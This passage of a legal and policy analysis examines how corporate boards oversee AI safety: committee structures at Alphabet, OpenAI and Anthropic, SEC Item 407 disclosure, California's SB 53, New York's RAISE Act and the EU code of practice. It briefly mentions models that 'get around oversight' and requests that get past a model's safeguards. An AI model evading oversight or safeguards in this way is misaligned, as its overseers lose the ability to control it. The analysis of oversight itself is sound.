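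SHARE's proposal only "requests" a change, so it would not have bound Alphabet even if it had passed. Stockholders who want to bind a board need a bylaw, as in *Hollinger*, and Page and Brin have enough votes to pass one if they vote together. They could probably give Alphabet a safety committee with an approval right over releases, but they could also abolish it. A safety committee at a founder-controlled company like this depends on the founders' continued support, whatever its charter contains.

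### Whether a separate committee would do better

The main argument for a separate committee is that it would bring more time and knowledge to AI safety. A full board has limited meeting time, which it must also spend on acquisitions, earnings and executive pay. Fan and Nguyen propose mandatory safety committees for startups, each with three AI safety experts recruited from universities, AI labs and private companies. They suggest that a venture capital association could keep a public list of candidates. They concede that the rule would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies it. Cost is a weaker objection at Alphabet, which made $91.4 billion of capital investments in 2025.

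SHARE worries most about fragmentation, because when a board and three committees share a risk, each can assume that another is dealing with it. Before the 737 MAX crashes, no part of Boeing's board was clearly responsible for airplane safety. Naming one committee also makes it easier to hold directors to account after a failure, since shareholders know whose minutes to ask for.

Alphabet replies that AI affects nearly everything it does, so the entire board, "not just a single committee", should oversee it. This is a serious argument, because if three directors are in charge of AI safety, the other seven may stop reading the test results and rely on a ten-minute summary. They may also come to see growth as their job and leave safety to the committee. At a company built around AI, releasing a major model is partly a strategic decision, and a committee that can only advise may hear about it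 after the board has committed to a date.

Technical expertise is another reason to favor the full board at Alphabet, though a weaker one than the company suggests. When it opposed the proposal, Alphabet emphasized the knowledge of Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. None of them is independent, so none could sit on the Risk and Compliance Committee. They are among the directors who know Google's AI best, but they also have the strongest reasons to want it launched. John Hennessy, the board's chair, is independent and a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, his field's highest honor. He isn't on the committee either, but he could attend its meetings because Alphabet opens them to all directors.

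Assigning AI oversight to an audit committee has some practical advantages, since such committees already have independent members, regular meetings and experience of questioning managers with the help of outside experts. But SHARE's proposal also said that the Audit Committee would bring "specialized expertise" to AI, and it is hard to see how, because changing a charter doesn't teach directors about AI models. To oversee AI properly, an audit committee would need technical advisers or a new member with technical knowledge.

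A committee and the full board can share oversight of AI risk, as they do with financial statements. An audit committee checks the statements in detail, and the whole board still answers for the result. The same arrangement could work for AI if the charter specified which test results managers must bring to the committee, and which of those the committee must pass on to the other directors before a release. Alphabet could add such a clause to its Risk and Compliance Committee charter. The committee would lose very little flexibility, because it could still look into anything else.

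## What laws and listing rules make companies disclose

None of the main US disclosure rules requires an AI company to publish the powers of its board safety committee. Securities rules make listed companies describe how their boards oversee risk in general, and California and New York make large AI developers describe their "internal governance practices". A company can comply with all of these rules without mentioning a safety committee. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring this disclosure. It calls for a board committee or similar body to oversee the most serious risks, but companies give the details mainly to a regulator.

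### Item 407

Companies listed in the US must describe their corporate governance under Item 407 of Regulation S-K, part of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rules. Paragraph (h) of eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight of the registrant", meaning the company itself. This normally appears in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The rule doesn't require the company to list its risks, match each one to a committee, or explain what a committee can do about them. The description can be as general as Alphabet's statement that a committee oversees AI risk "as needed".

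Item 407 is much more specific about audit, nominating and compensation committees. A company must name their members, say how many times they met and describe their functions. If one of these committees has a charter that isn't on the company's website, the company must attach a copy to its proxy statement at least every three years, or sooner after a material change.

None of these requirements applies to a separate safety committee. Item 407 extends to committees "performing similar functions", so a company can't avoid it by renaming its audit committee, but overseeing AI safety is not similar to checking accounts, choosing directors or setting pay. Boeing does more than Item 407 requires when it publishes the charter of its Aerospace Safety Committee.

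The rules therefore require less disclosure about AI oversight from a company that takes AI safety seriously enough to create a dedicated committee than from one that gives the job to its audit committee. If Alphabet's board had accepted SHARE's proposal and written AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter, Item 407 would have required Alphabet to make that wording available. If the board had given the same job to a new AI safety committee, Alphabet could have kept the charter private.

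Under the attendance rule, a company must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the combined meetings of the board and that director's committees, including any safety committee. Suppose the invented company Larch AI were listed, and its board met ten times in one year and its safety committee three times. A member who attended every board meeting but no safety committee meetings would have attended 10 out of 13, or 77%, and Larch would not have to name them.

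The stock exchanges' listing rules don't fill the gap. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require a charter for the audit committee, according to Cooley's *Audit Committee Disclosure*. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) adds that the New York exchange requires audit committees to discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk, though other bodies may share responsibility for overseeing that risk.

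The SEC seems unlikely to require more disclosure soon. In February 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, criticized disclosure rules that effectively press companies to adopt particular governance practices, calling this "regulation by shaming", according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. The changes the SEC proposed on November 13 concern executive and director pay, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*. But JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists parts of Item 407, such as disclosure of a company's policy on directors' attendance at annual meetings, among the other areas the agency could reconsider.

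### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to both private and listed companies since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

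The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, two of which relate to who makes decisions. The developer must describe its approach to reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and its approach to "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The list does not mention directors or define internal governance.

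Larch could therefore write that its head of safety reports to the chief executive and checks that staff follow the framework. That would probably be enough whether a committee of four directors had to approve every release or no director had ever discussed safety.

SB 53 even gives companies a reason to leave the safety committee out of their frameworks. Suppose Larch's framework promises that the committee will approve every major release, and managers then ship one without its approval. Larch has broken its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty. If the framework had never mentioned the committee, the release would have broken only an internal rule. A cautious lawyer would advise Larch to omit the promise, or to write that the committee "may" review releases.

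A company that includes the promise anyway gives its committee some protection, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larch's board could still abolish the approval right by an ordinary majority vote, but the company would have to explain publicly why it removed the right from the framework.

A company can go well beyond what California's SB 53 requires on governance without disclosing that it has a safety committee. For example, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out who decides on releases and what the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must receive or approve, but it doesn't mention the safety and risk committee.

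OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework focuses on models deployed externally, although SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight. OpenAI could comply fully with this requirement without disclosing whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop an internal test.

Developers may redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company would find it hard to defend redacting a sentence such as "the committee may halt a release" as a trade secret, but the law doesn't require that sentence, so the company can leave it out of the framework altogether.

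SB 53 also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements, in its framework or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Larch announced that its safety committee had approved a model when the committee had never met, California could probably sue. An ambiguous statement would be much safer for the company. For example, OpenAI's 2024 statement that the SSC could delay a release "along with the full board" would be hard to challenge because it would be true on at least one reading.

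The penalty for making a false statement or failing to follow the framework is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

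SB 53's rules on internal reporting could help directors more than its rules on publication. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. At Blue Bell, by contrast, managers decided which test results the directors heard about. At OpenAI, the SSC's chair should also receive whatever the for-profit's board receives under SB 53. A quarterly report would often come too late to stop a particular release, but directors who had received several warnings could not easily claim that they had not been told.

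### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amendments removed a requirement to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and put California's framework in its place, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The public would have learned little about boards from the removed requirement, because a company could have designated only managers.

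The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same item on internal governance practices, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. Larch's sentence about its head of safety might satisfy California's law but fall short of New York's, depending on how strictly New York interprets "in detail".

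New York has set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to make that judgment, and a research center at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and can owe $1,000 for each day they fail to file it or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

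A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would go further and require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The bill doesn't mention boards either, but the office would have to consider industry best practices and international standards, and Europe already has a standard that covers board oversight.

### The EU's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

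The chapter's measure on responsibility calls for each company to assign the oversight, management, monitoring and checking of systemic risk to specific parts of the organization. Oversight should go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. A company can meet the oversight provision by using a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. None of the American rules comes this close to calling for a board safety committee.

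Even so, the measure assigns responsibility without requiring specific powers. A committee that only reads reports and gives advice could count as overseeing systemic risk, so a company could comply without giving its committee a halt power or an approval right. A related measure has more practical effect because it asks companies to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money and access to information. It would clearly be relevant to the SSC, which had no permanent staff after the 2025 restructuring.

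Each company must describe in its framework how it has allocated these responsibilities. It must send the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office, which regulates these models, within five business days of confirming it. The company publishes a summarized version only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know which directors oversee a model's risks when shareholders do not.

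### Requiring a committee

Under Item 407, a company must "state whether or not" it has audit, nominating and compensation committees. If it lacks a nominating or compensation committee, it must explain why its board considers that appropriate. The requirement to have these committees comes mostly from the stock exchanges' listing rules. Fan and Nguyen, who want state corporate law to require safety committees at AI startups, overstate Item 407 when they present it as a precedent that already imposes all three committees on listed companies.

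This distinction suggests a milder reform. A rule could let AI companies choose whether to have a safety committee, but require those without one to explain why and name the directors who do its work instead. Alphabet could then keep the flexibility it wants, and its shareholders would still know which directors oversee safety.

Fan and Nguyen support a stronger rule by pointing to experts who joined OpenAI to work on safety and left in 2024 because they believed it had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. Their departures are good evidence that OpenAI's voluntary structure had not satisfied them, but weaker evidence that a mandatory committee would have, because the committee Fan and Nguyen propose would mostly review and recommend. The proposal includes no duty to publish the committee's charter, so outsiders would know that every AI startup had such a committee but might know no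 more about its powers than they know about Anthropic's.

Companies could also avoid a rule in state corporate law by choosing where to incorporate. If Delaware alone imposed the rule, a startup could incorporate in another state. A law like SB 53 is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on where the company is incorporated.

Some AI workers doubt that committees are the right remedy. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which a California State Assembly analysis quotes. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers reflects a similar concern.

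Audits could strengthen both approaches. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law has no such requirement, but The Paypers reports that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 does require independent audits. If Larch's framework promised committee approval, an auditor could ask for the minutes of each decision, but if it omitted the committee, the auditor would have nothing to compare with what the directors did.

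Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including governance and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment with them. A better description of a committee would help outsiders judge it but would not give its members any new power.

### The case for secrecy

Officials already receive much more than the public does:

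| Source of the duty | What the public can see | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary for safety | The full framework |
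| OpenAI's memorandum with California | The memorandum | The SSC's approval contract, and advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority |

California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Lawmakers reasoned that such information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is the strongest argument for secrecy, and it also applies to a committee's papers. If Larch's directors learn that a certain kind of request gets past the model's safeguards, attackers could learn what to try from published minutes.

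Directors may also speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they said. A member who suspects, but isn't sure, that a test is flawed should be able to say so without starting a public scandal. Publishing every discussion would probably lead to shorter minutes and more conversations outside the meeting. Shareholders can already demand minutes if they show a proper purpose, which creates some of the same pressure.

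Trade secrets are a narrower concern, because competitors would learn much less from a committee's charter than from its agendas or briefing papers. An agenda could show that a new model was nearly ready, and briefing papers could reveal how the company trained it.

These arguments support keeping the committee's deliberations private, but not its powers. Without disclosing any test results, a company could publish who sits on the committee, which decisions need its approval, how many votes a delay takes and who can overrule it. Shareholders have for years been able to read audit committees' charters, but not their conversations about a suspected fraud. Boeing publishes its safety committee's charter even though it also builds military aircraft.

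If a charter required committee approval only when a model passed a certain score on a hacking test, publishing that score would let outside experts notice if it was too high. Managers could design the test so that the model stayed just below the threshold, but they would know the threshold whether or not it was published. A few details might still need protection. If a detail would help an attacker, the company could redact it and explain why, as SB 53 already allows.

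The SEC chairman's worry about shaming companies into particular practices deserves more attention. If companies had to publish safety committee charters, some might create a committee for show, or rewrite a strong charter in vaguer language to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Requiring companies to explain who oversees AI safety, without requiring them to have a committee, would make committees created for show less likely. Vague charters are harder to prevent, but a rule could require companies to state plainly whether the committee can stop a release without the full board's agreement.

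Publishing a committee's powers would also leave outsiders unsure whether directors ever used them. Companies could add a yearly count of meetings, reviews and delays. Zico Kolter testified publicly about the SSC's two formal requests for delay, apparently without revealing anything useful to an attacker. If a company releases only two or three models a year, readers could work out which model a count refers to, so the company might publish the count some months late.

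The easiest federal change would be to extend Item 407's charter disclosure requirements to safety committees, but that would reach only companies that file with the SEC. It could also miss the SSC even if OpenAI Group PBC listed its shares, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit. California's framework rule has the same weakness, because it counts affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers to cover but places the duty to publish on the developer itself. To reach a structure like OpenAI's, either rule would have to cover any committee that oversees the company's models, including a parent organization's.
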